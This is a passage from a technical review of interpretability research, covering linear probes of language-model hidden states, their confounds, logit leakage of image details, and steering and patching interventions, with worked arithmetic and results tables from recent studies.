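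They collected 12,293 such completions from each of two models and sorted the errors by an intervention. They blocked the model's attention to the person's name and measured how much its predictions changed. If they changed more than the average for correct answers, the researchers called the error associated, as in the Obama case. They called the other errors unassociated. They then tested how well several methods could separate each kind of error from correct answers. These are the AUCs for Llama-3-8B:

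| Method | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probe on the subject's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |

Page views, which require no access to the model, detected unassociated errors almost as well as the probes did, so much of the probes' success on these errors may come from recognising obscure subjects. Associated errors made up only 16% of Llama's errors overall, but nearly 30% among the most popular subjects, which users are more likely to ask about.

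The hidden states still held some information about truth. On associated errors, the best probe scored 0.69, while the answer's probability did no better than guessing. That score is too low for a dependable error detector, but it shows a gap between hidden states and outputs. Cheang and colleagues tested only short factual completions and did not ask the models how confident they were, so a better output-based method might have narrowed the gap.

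A probe can also pick up a task's difficulty instead of truth. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) studies agents, which are models that carry out a task in many steps, such as fixing a bug in a program. In its example, an agent attempts two tasks ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that uses only each task's failure rate gives every attempt at the easy task a score of 0.1 and every attempt at the hard task 0.9.

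There were ten failures and ten successes, which make 100 pairs. In 81 pairs, the failure was on the hard task and the success on the easy one, so the predictor ranks them correctly. It ranks one pair wrongly. The other 18 pairs compare attempts at the same task, where the scores tie and count as half:

AUC = (81 + 18/2) / 100 = 0.90

Within either task, however, the AUC is 0.5. The predictor has no idea which attempt will fail.

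The same thing happened on a much larger scale. Across 80,036 attempts at coding tasks, failure rates alone gave an AUC of 0.945 overall and 0.500 within tasks. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues then trained linear probes on two open models that had each attempted 500 tasks ten times. After one to ten turns, the probes' average AUC within tasks was 0.509 for one model and 0.513 for the other. For one of the models, three simple measures of how long the attempt had run so far beat the best probe at every stage when they pooled all the tasks.

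This result is weaker evidence against probes than it first appears. Early in an attempt, the outcome may depend on steps the agent has not yet taken, so there may be little for any probe to find. Measures of the agents' behaviour also became more informative later in the attempts. For one model, the data rule out a within-task AUC of about 0.55 or more, but not a faint signal of 0.53. The result does show that a high AUC across many questions doesn't establish that a probe can tell a right answer from a wrong one to the same question.

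### Probes that fail on new material

A probe that finds a general marker of truth should keep working when the statements or the prompt change. To test this, Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, first repeated Azaria and Mitchell's experiment and got almost the same results. Many of the original false statements were absurd, such as one about zebras flying, because the dataset's makers had filled in the blanks at random. Servedio and colleagues then made the test harder by replacing them with false statements that were about as plausible to the model as the true ones.

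For Llama 2 7B, the best probe's accuracy fell from 83% to 77%, or to 74% when trained on the old statements, so the probes did not depend entirely on absurdity. But they did much worse on the models' own answers to trivia questions. The researchers asked each question ten times and kept only those the model answered correctly about half the time, which removed most differences in difficulty. On questions from quiz websites that were not in the training data, average accuracy was at most 59% for Llama 2 and 58% for OPT-6.7b.

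The probe that Orgad and colleagues used to choose among 30 answers did much better on similar questions, but choosing the best answer is a different task from judging each one. They also used a newer model and read the words that give the answer, whereas Servedio and colleagues kept the original method of reading the last token. The poor results may therefore reflect the older probe more than what the models' hidden states contain.

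Small changes to the prompt can also make a probe perform worse. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, trained probes to predict the right option in multiple-choice questions from the hidden state just before the model answered. With the usual prompt, the average AUC was about 0.93. When they cut the prompt down to the question, the options and the word "Answer", the AUC of the same probes on the same models fell to about 0.82, although the right answers had not changed.

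They also built probes that can move from one model to another. These probes read how similar a hidden state is to the states that the same model produces for 300 fixed example questions, rather than the numbers in the hidden state itself, so models of different sizes can share one probe. With the usual prompt, a probe trained on another model did about 4 points worse than a probe of the same design trained on the model itself. With the short prompt, the transferred probe's AUC changed by only about 1 point, and it did better than the model's own probes.

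Bakker and Louizos suggest that a probe trained on one model picks up features that predict the answer well only for that model and style of prompt. These features don't transfer to other models, so a probe applied to a different model has less accuracy to lose when the prompt changes. They call this explanation tentative because they tested only one family of prompts.

Changing the subject matter had a similar effect. Standard probes that predicted whether a model would solve a competition maths problem had an AUC of 0.78 on new competition problems, but only 0.63 on school maths problems.

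### The case for linear probes

Researchers who rely on probes have a good reply to the objection that the probe works out the answer itself. A linear probe computes a single weighted sum, and many answers can't be computed that way from the information they depend on.

The copper question can be reduced to two ingredients. Let a be +1 if the premises imply that copper conducts electricity and −1 if they imply that it doesn't. Let b be +1 if the conclusion states that copper conducts and −1 if it states the opposite. The conclusion follows exactly when a and b match, or when a × b = 1. Now suppose that the hidden state holds a and b separately, and a linear probe gives the score

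s = w₁a + w₂b + c

For valid conclusions the two possible scores are c + (w₁ + w₂) and c − (w₁ + w₂). For invalid ones they are c + (w₁ − w₂) and c − (w₁ − w₂). Both pairs are centred on c, so if all four cases are equally common, the AUC is 0.5 whatever the weights. The probe can succeed only if the model has already combined a and b into something like their product. A small neural network used as the probe could multiply a and b itself, so its success would not show whether the model had already combined them.

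*Refit the Probe* (2026) includes a longer version of this problem, parity, which is the task of determining whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones. In models trained on parity, linear probes read the answer with at least 99.97% accuracy, while probes trained on shuffled labels stayed at 50%, so the models must have computed the answer themselves.

This argument doesn't replace the other controls. A linear probe with 4,096 weights can usually fit any labelling of a few thousand training examples, so only its performance on new examples counts. The argument also doesn't help when the probe can easily read a substitute for truth, which is often the case with length, familiarity and difficulty. And a large network may combine a and b as a by-product of other processing, without using the result.

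Several findings hold up against the relevant controls. In Villuri and colleagues' work, the probe succeeded on logic conclusions with the roles swapped and, more modestly, on short maze paths. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) also used a strict control. Its 50 probes might have succeeded just by detecting how far through a chain of reasoning each hidden state came from, so the controls shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes beat their controls, by an average AUC of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other.

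The factual results of Gekhman and colleagues also hold up fairly well. They compared answers to the same question, which removes differences in question difficulty, and their choice of training questions helped guard against the probe detecting only familiarity. But the probe could still be relying on other cues in the candidate answers, and it might do worse with a different prompt.

A linear probe misses any answer that the model holds in a more complicated form, but in practice the loss may be small. When *Refit the Probe* replaced linear probes with small neural networks in one test, accuracy rose from 96.1% to 96.9% for one model and from 80.4% to 85.2% for another. On models trained with a different kind of supervision, the neural networks recovered nothing extra and were generally less accurate.

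## How much is lost at each step from state to word

A hidden state usually holds far more information than the answer computed from it, and much of what is lost is irrelevant to the question. If someone asks whether a photo contains a dog, the answer shouldn't depend on the colour of the sofa. But a model can also lose the information the question asked for. In both cases, a probe does better on the hidden states than on the outputs, so the size of that gap means little until we know what information the probe extracted.

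### One question about a picture

To measure how much information survives at each step, Fedzechkina and colleagues asked three models with 7 to 11 billion parameters whether a picture contained a given object. The models had to answer in one word. The pictures were photographs and computer-generated scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders, plus copies with varying amounts of visual noise. The researchers trained probes to recover facts about the picture from the hidden states, from tuned-lens scores at every layer, and from different-length lists of final logits. No picture appeared in both the training and the test data.

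These are the results of linear probes for one of the models, Qwen3-VL-8B, on photographs:

| What the probe reads | Where the noise is | Where the object is | Whether a person is present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (guessing) | 33% | 11% | 50% |
| Best hidden state | 97% | 50% | 94% |
| Tuned-lens scores for YES and NO at every layer | 86% | 24% | 75% |
| Final logits of YES and NO | 59% | 11% | 50% |
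| About 70 final logits | 80% | 23% | 73% |
| Nearly 500 final logits | 91% | 45% | 92% |
| The same list with only the top 20 visible | 75% | 15% | 58% |

The noise covered the whole picture, only the object, or only its surroundings. The object could be in any of nine parts of the picture. The last column is for questions that aren't about people.

Noise affects the answer because it can hide the object. In LLaVA-7B, another of the three models, the strongest noise cut the average probability of YES from 84% to 3% on pictures that contained the object. Noise therefore moves the margin, so a probe can partly read the noise from two logits. A probe can't read the object's position or the presence of a person from those logits. Neither changes the right answer, so a model that answers well should lose this information.

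Longer lists reveal more because each token's logit is a separate weighted sum of the same final state. Suppose that adding a person to the background changes the final state h by an amount d. If w is the set of weights for one token, then

change in that token's logit = w · d

The logits of YES and NO may stay the same while the logit of "people" rises from 2 to 4. If YES has a logit of 20, the model will almost never write "people", but anyone who can see the logit of "people" can learn something about the background.

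The generated scenes show the same progression for the object's properties. Every question named the object's shape, and most added only one other detail, such as its colour. In one model, a probe on about a dozen logits, for spellings of yes and no, identified the shape 61% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. With about 80 logits, it was right 99% of the time. For size and material, which most questions left out, accuracy with 80 logits was around 70%, compared with 50% for guessing. Details the question mentioned were easier to recover, but the logits also carried some information about those it left out.

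In the scenes generated by Fedzechkina and colleagues, the best hidden state of Qwen3-VL-8B predicted which colours appeared among the background objects with 69% accuracy, and which materials with 58%, where guessing gives 50%. About 70 logits gave 65% for colours and 50% for materials. The hidden-state accuracies are low for what the paper calls an "oracle" that retains everything about the scene. However, the hidden states came only from the position where the model answers, and the vectors for the picture itself may hold more.

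They also conclude that a list of final logits leaks about as much as an equally long list of tuned-lens scores, although only the lens requires access to the model's internals. The table shows that this is true of linear probes, but the two lists look equal only when the probe is simple. When the researchers gave the lens scores for YES and NO to a small neural network, it detected people with 90% accuracy instead of 75% and located the object 41% of the time instead of 24%.

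The choice of probe also explains an odd result from the generated scenes, where accuracy peaked at 30 to 80 logits and then fell. A longer list of logits includes everything in a shorter one, so accuracy must have fallen because the probes overfitted their training data.

### What twenty logits reveal

To imitate a commercial interface, the researchers kept only the 20 highest logits for each answer and set the rest to the lowest of those 20. A probe could still tell fairly well where the noise was, but it detected people with only 58% accuracy, compared with 92% for the full list (last row of the table). Accuracy was 58% and 62% for the other two models.

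For these photographs, the attack did slightly better than guessing, although Fedzechkina and colleagues describe such interfaces as reliably revealing many attributes. A weak signal can still matter for privacy if someone collects many answers about the same person or place. The attack also needs little training data. In tests on two properties of the generated scenes, probes beat guessing after training on 100 queries and improved little beyond about 5,000.

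Fewer developers now offer even 20 alternatives per token. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, announced that Google's interface would return up to 20 for each token. According to *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), Google withdrew the feature starting with Gemini 3.0 Pro. OpenAI offered 20 for GPT-4.1 but at most 5, and only in some configurations, for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Anthropic has never offered any for Claude. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, checked OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 500 models, and found that 23% of the endpoints they could reach returned between 5 and 20.

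### When the model loses what the question asked for

Many questions about a scene depend on how far away things are. *CueClash* (Dan, 2026) tested models on generated scenes in which the flat picture often misleads. In one, a pink cube would easily fit between two other objects, because it is 1.12 units wide and the gap is 1.85. But the cube is much closer to the camera, so in the picture it is 132 pixels wide and the gap is only 60. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash all answered that the cube does not fit. When they also saw a map of the scene from above, all three answered correctly.

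The weights of those models are private, so Dan used two smaller open ones, Qwen3-VL-4B and Qwen3-VL-8B, and estimated each object's depth with a linear probe on the vectors for the part of the picture it covered. Dan measured the probe's accuracy with R², the share of the variation in depth that the probe accounts for, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. For the 4B model, R² was already 0.86 at the input to the language model, the part that produces words, and reached 0.93 at layer 16.

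The model's outputs were much worse. When Dan asked the 4B model to map the scene from above by listing coordinates, the ratio of depth to width in its maps was only a quarter of the true ratio. The next table compares how often each source correctly judged 600 true-or-false statements about the scenes.

| Source of the verdict | Qwen3-VL-4B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Layout read by the probe | 80.2% | 70.8% |
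| Map drawn by the model | 31.5% | 38.1% |
| Model's own answer | 61.8% | 63.3% |

The maps scored below 50% partly because Dan counted near-ties as wrong, and the 4B model placed many objects at almost the same depth. The comparison also favours the probe, which was trained on true positions and given the outline of each object, while the model had no examples. The probe may not have needed the model, since the same kind of regression on exact pixel measurements had an R² of 0.87. The hidden states evidently preserved the picture's information about depth, but this does not show that the model had worked out the layout.

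A further test makes it harder to blame the wrong answers on lost information. Dan gave the two open models the exact ground coordinates in words instead of a picture, and they scored 53.0% and 55.8%, little better than guessing. They would probably have answered badly even if every depth had reached the last layer intact. The three larger models scored 99% to 100% given coordinates and a definition of each relation, but only 76% to 86% from pictures. They can clearly do the geometry, so they must fail either to recover the layout from the picture or to use it, and nobody can tell which without access to their hidden states.

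In the 4B model, a probe at the last token of an object's name in the statement could still read the object's depth with an R² of 0.88. Dan then placed a probe at the position where the model answers and tested it on statements for which the flat picture misleads, leaving out those about which object is closer. This probe recovered the right verdict 65.8% of the time, compared with 51.0% for the model's answers. But a classifier given only pixel measurements did about as well, at 65.2%, so there is little evidence that the model ever combined the depths into a correct verdict.

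*Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026) found a similar pattern with diagrams. Linear probes could read every tested property from the vision encoder, the part of a model that processes the image, and the information was still present in the language model's vectors for the image.

A correct answer can also appear in the middle layers and then give way to a more familiar one. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested two Qwen models on pictures altered to show an unexpected number of items. In 49.8% of the cases where the 3-billion-parameter model gave the expected number instead of the true one, and 62.5% of such cases for the 7-billion-parameter model, a probe at some middle layer gave the true number a probability above 50% before the expected number took over. These figures may be somewhat high, since the probes were small neural networks and success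 at any one of many layers counted.

*Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) reports that models register a blue banana's unusual colour almost as strongly when they call it yellow as when they answer correctly. Across 3,451 answers from seven models, the strength of this signal predicted correctness with an AUC of only 0.528. The study measured strength by how far the hidden states moved when a blue banana replaced a yellow one. This movement shows that the models registered a difference, but not necessarily that they identified the colour as blue. If "blue" scores just below "yellow" at the last layer, a short list of the top logits should show it in second place.

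Information can also fade during a reply. *The First to Know* found that the logits for the first token were enough to tell whether a question about a picture was unanswerable. It also found that this signal gradually disappeared from the logits of later tokens. An evaluator who records logits only at the end of a reply may miss the signal.

### What repeated sampling can replace

Estimating probabilities from repeated samples becomes impractical when the margin is large. At a margin of 9, NO appears about once in 8,100 samples, and a 95% chance of seeing it at least once requires about 24,000 samples.

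Ranking two statements by sampling is harder still. Suppose a true statement has a margin of 10 and a false one a margin of 9. The logits show the correct order immediately. In 1,000 samples of each, the expected number of NOs is 0.05 for the true statement and 0.12 for the false one, so the evaluator will probably see 2,000 YESes and learn nothing about the order. The evaluator needs about 110,000 samples of each statement for the expected difference in NOs to be twice its typical random error.

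Many interfaces let users reduce the number of samples needed by raising the temperature, a setting T that divides every logit before the software computes probabilities. At T = 2, a margin of 9 becomes 4.5, and NO appears once in about 91 choices between the two words. The same ranking then takes about 3,800 samples of each statement, not counting replies that use other words.

Sampling also works badly for the low logits that reveal background details. Fedzechkina and colleagues are right in principle that a user can recover leaked information through repeated queries. But in the earlier example, where YES has a logit of 20, "people" would appear about once in 9 million samples if its logit were 4, and once in 66 million if it were 2.

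Chauvin and colleagues used altered versions of five open models to test ways of detecting whether a company had changed the model behind its interface. Their method, which tracks the log probabilities of a single token, had an AUC of 0.915, compared with 0.670 for a method that compares samples of text. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly tests would cost $0.14 a year with their method and $146 with text samples. They also found that log probabilities fluctuate slightly between identical requests, so an evaluator comparing two close margins should average several readings.

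An answer that never appears in the samples may still be possible. If its probability is p, the chance that 1,000 independent samples all miss it is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% gives

p ≈ 3/1,000 = 0.3%

If an answer never appears in 1,000 samples, an evaluator can say with 95% confidence that its probability is below about 0.3%, but not that it is zero. An answer with a probability of 0.1% would be missing from 1,000 samples more than a third of the time. Gekhman and colleagues found no right answer in 1,000 attempts on some questions, but they had the models' weights and could calculate the probability of a missing answer directly. An evaluator with only text has to rely on the upper bound.

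### Matching access to the loss

| What the answer leaves out | Access that can recover it |
|---|---|
| A ranking hidden behind confident YESes | Logits of YES and NO, or many samples if the margins are small |
| A rare answer | The probability of each token in that answer, or samples if it isn't too rare |
| Details the question didn't ask for | Several hundred logits or the hidden states; 20 logits reveal little |
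| An answer that later layers override | A short list of logits if it remains a close second, otherwise earlier hidden states |
| Facts that the model never combined into an answer | Hidden states, plus an outside tool that does the remaining work |

Text alone can reveal more than the third row suggests, because an evaluator who wants to know whether a photo contains a person can ask the model. The leak matters mainly when someone can see the logits but can't choose the question, or when the developer has trained the model to refuse to answer it.

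## Does the decoded information affect the answer?

To test whether a model uses the information that a probe reads, researchers change the hidden state during a run and see whether the answer changes. The two main methods are steering, which adds a direction to a hidden state, and patching, which copies in a state from another run.

### How the two methods work

To steer a model on the copper question, a researcher might average the hidden states for valid conclusions and subtract the average for invalid ones. Call the difference v. The model processes a new question as usual up to the chosen layer, where the researcher replaces its state h with

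h′ = h + αv

and lets the remaining layers run. The number α sets the strength of the push. If later layers use v to judge validity, a positive α should move the margin towards YES and a negative one towards NO.

Patching needs two prompts. The researcher runs the model on a donor prompt, whose premises imply that copper conducts electricity, and saves the state at one layer and position. The model then processes a recipient prompt, whose premises imply the opposite, and the researcher swaps in the saved state at the same place. The effect is

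Δm = margin after the swap − original margin

and a positive value means that the donor's state pushed the answer towards YES, which is the donor's answer.

A positive result shows that changing the state at that point can change the answer, but it doesn't prove that the model relied on the same information before the intervention. A null result is harder to interpret, because the model may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere, or the change may have been too weak or in the wrong direction.

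Steering and patching both need a control because it is easy to correct a wrong answer by accident. On a yes-or-no question, any disturbance that flips a wrong answer makes it right. Researchers therefore compare steering with adding a random vector of the same length. For patching, they use a control donor, such as a different prompt with the same answer as the recipient.

### Steering towards the probe's answer

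Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, tested whether steering a model towards a probe's answer corrects the model's errors. Each prompt paired several names with tasks, added distracting text and asked which task went with one of the names. The pairings were random, so the probe could not have learned them in advance. The models came from Pythia, an open family with published checkpoints (copies saved at different stages of training).

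Whenever the probe and the model disagreed, the researchers pushed the state from the model's answer towards the probe's by half the state's length. They also tried pushing it towards the right answer and, separately, in a random direction. The table shows the share of errors each push corrected.

| Model | Training step | Errors | Push towards right answer | Push towards probe's answer | Random push |
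|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 1,000 | 324 | 3% | 1% | 2% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 8,000 | 298 | 80% | 19% | 4% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 143,000 | 271 | 89% | 64% | 8% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1,000 | 221 | 13% | 8% | 2% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 8,000 | 214 | 46% | 16% | 3% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 143,000 | 182 | 87% | 55% | 8% |

By the end of training, pushing the smaller model towards the probe's answer corrected about eight times as many of its errors as a random push did. These corrections used information in the model's own hidden states. Pushing towards the right answer is weaker evidence because the researchers supplied that answer, so it shows only that the later layers respond to a push.

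The two pushes are identical whenever the probe is right, so the gap between 80% and 19% at step 8,000 means the probe was wrong on at least 61% of the smaller model's errors. Much of the later improvement probably came from better probe readings. In the larger model, the response to the right answer also grew, from 46% to 87%. Ravulapalli and Chadha saved only totals, so they can't say how much each change contributed.

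Counting only corrected errors overstates the benefit of steering, because steering also makes some right answers wrong. At step 8,000, steering towards the probe's answer lowered the smaller model's overall accuracy from 25.5% to 23.8%. The totals imply that it corrected 56 wrong answers but made 63 of the 102 right answers wrong. At the last checkpoint, it raised accuracy from 32.3% to 75.3% and made only about two right answers wrong.

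An evaluator might still have found the same information in the outputs. In a separate test on 193 errors from the fully trained 1.4B model, the researchers trained one classifier on the final hidden state and another on the logits of the 25 candidate tasks. The hidden-state classifier was right 14% of the time and the logit classifier 18%, with no detectable difference in the quality of their probabilities. Both had little training data and were tested on new wording, so this is weak evidence that the two signals hold equal information. But it means the steering result alone can't establish an advantage for hidden states over logits.

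On real Python programs, the probe read the final value of a variable. Steering a DeepSeek model towards that value had a repair rate of 0.49, while the control, steering towards a wrong value, had a rate of 0.33. Much of the apparent benefit therefore did not depend on which value the model was steered towards.

A probe can also read a property that hardly affects the model's behaviour. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) studied small models trained on sequences of balanced brackets. Probes could read how deeply each bracket was nested, even in unfamiliar kinds of sequence. But removing the directions the probes used had almost no effect on the models' output.

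*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) found a more mixed result for a probe that separates true from false statements. The study used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a hidden state into a small number of recurring features. Removing the features closest to the probe's direction rarely changed the model's behaviour. Removing features chosen for both their closeness to that direction and their level of activity changed it nearly three times as often, in 17.6% of cases. The probe therefore helped to find features that the model relies on, but its direction alone was a poor guide to them.

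### Evidence that takes effect late

*Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* also tested whether the true counts that probes could read in the middle layers affected the answers. The researchers used 197 pairs of pictures, each with a normal picture and an edited one, such as an ostrich with two legs and one with three. Qwen2.5-VL-3B counted correctly in 138 of the normal pictures but only 6 of the edited ones.

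The researchers ran the model on the normal picture and replaced the state at the last token of the prompt with the state from the edited picture, one layer at a time. They measured the margin between the edited count and the usual one. The margin shifted by an average of 0.067 when they replaced the state after layer 26, 0.223 after layer 27 and 0.301 after the last layer.

Swapping the final state reproduces the output for the edited picture, so the last figure, 0.301, is the full average effect of the edit. The edit raises the odds of the edited count against the usual one by only about 35%, which is rarely enough to change the answer. A swap after layer 26 produces less than a quarter of the full effect, and a swap after layer 27 produces about three-quarters.

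Nearly all of the jump at layer 27 comes from attention, which suggests that most of the evidence behind the answer reached the last token at that layer. A probe could read the number at the same position in earlier layers, but it had contributed little to the answer.

The researchers patched one model this way and tried control donors on only 12 pairs. For two other models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-7B, they measured how well changes in the probe's reading predicted changes in the output. The relationship was strong only in the later layers, as in the 3B model. But a correlation can't show that the reading caused the output to change.

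The study also tested how all three models' answers on twelve benchmarks changed as each picture was blurred in seven steps. Depending on the model, the answer stayed the same at every step for 29% to 48% of questions, even after outlines had disappeared. On RePOPE, a benchmark about whether objects are present, overall accuracy fell from 92.7% to 56.8%, but 93.3% of the unchanged answers were correct.

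The paper treats these unchanged answers as a sign that the models made limited use of visual detail, but a model that did use the detail in the original picture could also give the same answer under blur. It might correctly answer from a clear picture that there is no dog, and also answer "no" whenever a picture is too blurred to make out.

### Evidence that takes effect early

*From Perception to Integration* (Xu, Tiwari and Zhang, 2026) reports an effect much earlier in the model. The researchers showed four models pictures of simple shapes and asked for a marked object's colour, the side with more dots, the position of one object relative to another, or the full shape of a partly hidden object. Each donor and recipient formed a matched pair with different answers. The researchers replaced the states at all the image positions, rather than at the last token of the prompt.

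As a control, they used a donor from another pair that had the same answer as the recipient. They compared how often each donor moved the margin towards the matched donor's answer:

effect = 100 × (share moved by matched donors − share moved by control donors)

Matched donors had a clear advantage in the early and middle layers. By the last layer tested, it was less consistent, although probes could still decode some of the answers there. The experiment was small, with 18 to 25 usable pairs per model for three of the tasks and 48 to 75 for the fourth. The measure also doesn't capture how far the margin moved or whether the answer changed.

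These results are compatible with the late effect in the ostrich experiment because the two studies changed different positions. Visual evidence starts at the image positions, and attention later copies some of it to the end of the prompt. Changing the image positions has little effect after this copying, and changing the last token works only after it.

Xu and colleagues also asked the models which side of a scene contains more red circles when many of the shapes are partly hidden, a question that combines several of these judgments. Without written reasoning, the models averaged between 87% and 91% on the separate tasks but only 58.6% on the combined one, where guessing gives 50%. The patching results show that the models can use the evidence for a simple judgment, but not that the same evidence will affect an answer that depends on several judgments at once.

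### When only parts of the solution are readable

Dai, Wang and Xie (2026), in *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer*, tested this with pictures of up to eight cards. Each card described an item's cost, weight, colour and compatibility with other items, and the model had to choose the one set of items that met every requirement. On 362 of 400 eight-card pictures, Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered every question about individual cards correctly, but it chose the correct set on only 5.8% of those pictures.

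The researchers trained probes on the model's internal state at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. For eight-card pictures, the probes predicted whether a given item belonged to the right set with an AUC between 0.69 and 0.73, depending on the model. They were worse at predicting whether the model's answer would be valid, with AUCs between 0.52 and 0.61.

The higher scores don't mean the models had found the solution. A cheap item that is compatible with many others is more likely to belong to the right set, and a probe could pick up those properties separately. Even fairly good guesses about each item may not produce a valid set.

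For the patching test, Dai and colleagues made one wrong item look attractive without changing the correct set, then kept the cases in which this change turned a correct answer into an incorrect one. The matched donor came from the original picture, and the control donor came from a different picture with a different solution. The table shows the percentage-point difference between how often matched and control donors restored a valid answer, in 99 four-card cases with Qwen2.5-VL-3B.

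| Positions replaced | After layer 0 | After layer 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Image only | 96.0 | 37.4 |
| Text only | No advantage | 36.4 |
| Whole prompt | 96.0 | 87.9 |

The first column is roughly as expected, because replacing the states this early is much like showing the model the original picture. The second column supports the explanation based on positions. By layer 24, some of the evidence had reached the text positions, so replacing only the states at the image positions left part of the altered evidence in place.

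After layer 27, even replacing the whole prompt restored only 3% of answers, compared with 2% for control donors, probably because the relevant information from the altered prompt had already reached the answer's own tokens in earlier layers. The exact layer where this drop occurred varied between models, and the other four models had only 6 to 13 usable cases each for eight-card pictures.

Patching a whole state copies everything in it, including the prices, colours and compatibility lists. The experiment therefore shows that evidence passing through these layers affects the decision, but not that the model uses the set-membership signal the probe found. Testing that would require changing only that signal in the state.

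### Steering when the answer can't be read

Steering can also work when tools fail to find an answer. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) tested twelve simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital or a word's first letter, on six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. To make a "function vector" for each task, Nadaf took the average hidden state at the end of prompts with worked examples and subtracted the average for prompts without them. Adding this vector to the hidden state for a new prompt often made the model do the task without examples.

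Nadaf then looked for the right answers in the unsteered states. In 10 of the 72 combinations of task and model, steering worked but the logit lens found the answer less than 10% of the time, even when the answer only had to be among its top ten words. A simplified tuned lens made little difference. A small neural network recovered the answer in five of the ten combinations. In the other five, none of the three tools found it, although steering was between 46% and 90% accurate.

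One explanation is that the vector specifies the task, and later layers then work out the answer. In that case, the unsteered state wouldn't have to contain the answer. This fits the finding that steering worked best in the early layers, whereas answers usually became readable more than 20 layers later. An intervention might therefore produce the right answer even when that answer can't be read from the unsteered state.

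Three of the five cases concern the colours of objects. There are so few common colours that a control network trained on shuffled labels scored between 88% and 99%. The real network could hardly have scored much higher, so its failure to do so is weak evidence about what the states contained.

The logit lens may also have been applied to the wrong token. In one test, steering made a Llama model name the right capital up to 88% of the time, but even after steering, the right word was among the lens's top ten at most 7.8% of the time at any layer. At the last layer, the lens shows the model's own scores for the next token, so these figures can't both describe the same token. Nadaf accepted an answer anywhere in the first five tokens but applied the lens only to the first, which probably explains the difference.

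The opposite pattern, in which the lens could read the answer but steering failed, occurred in only 3 of the 72 combinations, all involving Mistral models. These failures don't prove that the models ignore the answer, because Nadaf tested only one way of building the vector.

### States the model never visits

An intervention can create a hidden state that no ordinary prompt would produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a circle of radius r that contains all of a model's natural states. A patch that combines the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r), two points on the circle's edge, produces (r, r). This point is outside the circle, √2 times as far from the centre as the edge is. Grant, Han and colleagues also found that three common methods, including steering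 with a difference of averages, moved real models' states away from their usual range.

This can be harmless if the next layer's weights cancel out the added part, just as changes at right angles to the margin's weights don't affect the margin. But an unnatural state can also activate a pathway that the model doesn't normally use, and the answer may then change as the researcher predicted but for a different reason.

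This objection applies to the experiments of Ravulapalli and Chadha, whose pushes were half as long as the state. Their random pushes rule out general disruption as the main cause of the corrections, but not an unusual pathway that responds only to the chosen direction. Patching a whole state is somewhat safer because the model produced that state, but later layers process it alongside states from a different prompt, a combination that might never arise naturally.

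Researchers have begun to develop remedies. Grant and colleagues add a penalty that keeps altered states closer to natural ones, and it did so without reducing accuracy in a test on a 7-billion-parameter model. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) moves the state along a curve fitted to natural states instead of in a straight line.

A null result applies only to the question and output that the researcher tested. Information about a person in the background may not affect whether a model reports a dog, but it could determine the model's answer to a question about people. The result can also depend on which part of a reply is tested. In an exploratory test on written reasoning, *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) found that swapping a state usually changed which candidate answer the model mentioned next but almost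 never changed its final answer.

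## What written reasoning adds and what it leaves out

Most of the studies so far compared a model's hidden states with a short answer given straight after the question. Many models now write out their reasoning first, in a chain of thought, which changes what both the states and the outputs can reveal. Qwen3-0.6B, the small model that answered YES to every logic question when it answered directly, reached 90% accuracy when it could reason in writing, about the same as the probe on its hidden states.

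### How writing adds computation

In a model with 32 layers, layer 20 can use what layer 19 computed for earlier tokens, but not what layer 30 computed for them. This means only layers 31 and 32 can use an intermediate result that first appears at layer 30. If the model writes the result down as a token, that token goes back in at the first layer, and all 32 layers can use it. After 200 written tokens, a result can in principle have passed through 201 × 32 = 6,432 layers.

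A state at the end of a long text can therefore hold an answer that no state held when the question ended. This doesn't break the data-processing inequality. Write X for the prompt, Y for the written reasoning, h for the state at the end of the question and h′ for the state just before the answer. A model that answers directly computes its answer from h alone. A model that reasons first computes it from h′, which depends on the whole prompt and everything written since, so h′ can hold more about the right verdict V than h did. The limit that remains is

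I(V; h′) ≤ I(V; X, Y) = I(V; X)

The two right-hand terms are equal because the model produced Y from X and, at most, some random draws unrelated to V. Writing therefore adds usable information without adding Shannon information.

How much written reasoning helps depends on the task. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* tested two models on 25 tasks, asking once for the answer alone and once for step-by-step reasoning.

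| Task | Llama 3.1 8B, direct | Llama, with reasoning | Qwen 2.5 7B, direct | Qwen, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 9% | 85% | 20% | 90% |
| Arithmetic in several steps | 0% | 66% | 2% | 89% |
| Everyday yes-or-no questions (StrategyQA) | 64% | 75% | 69% | 74% |
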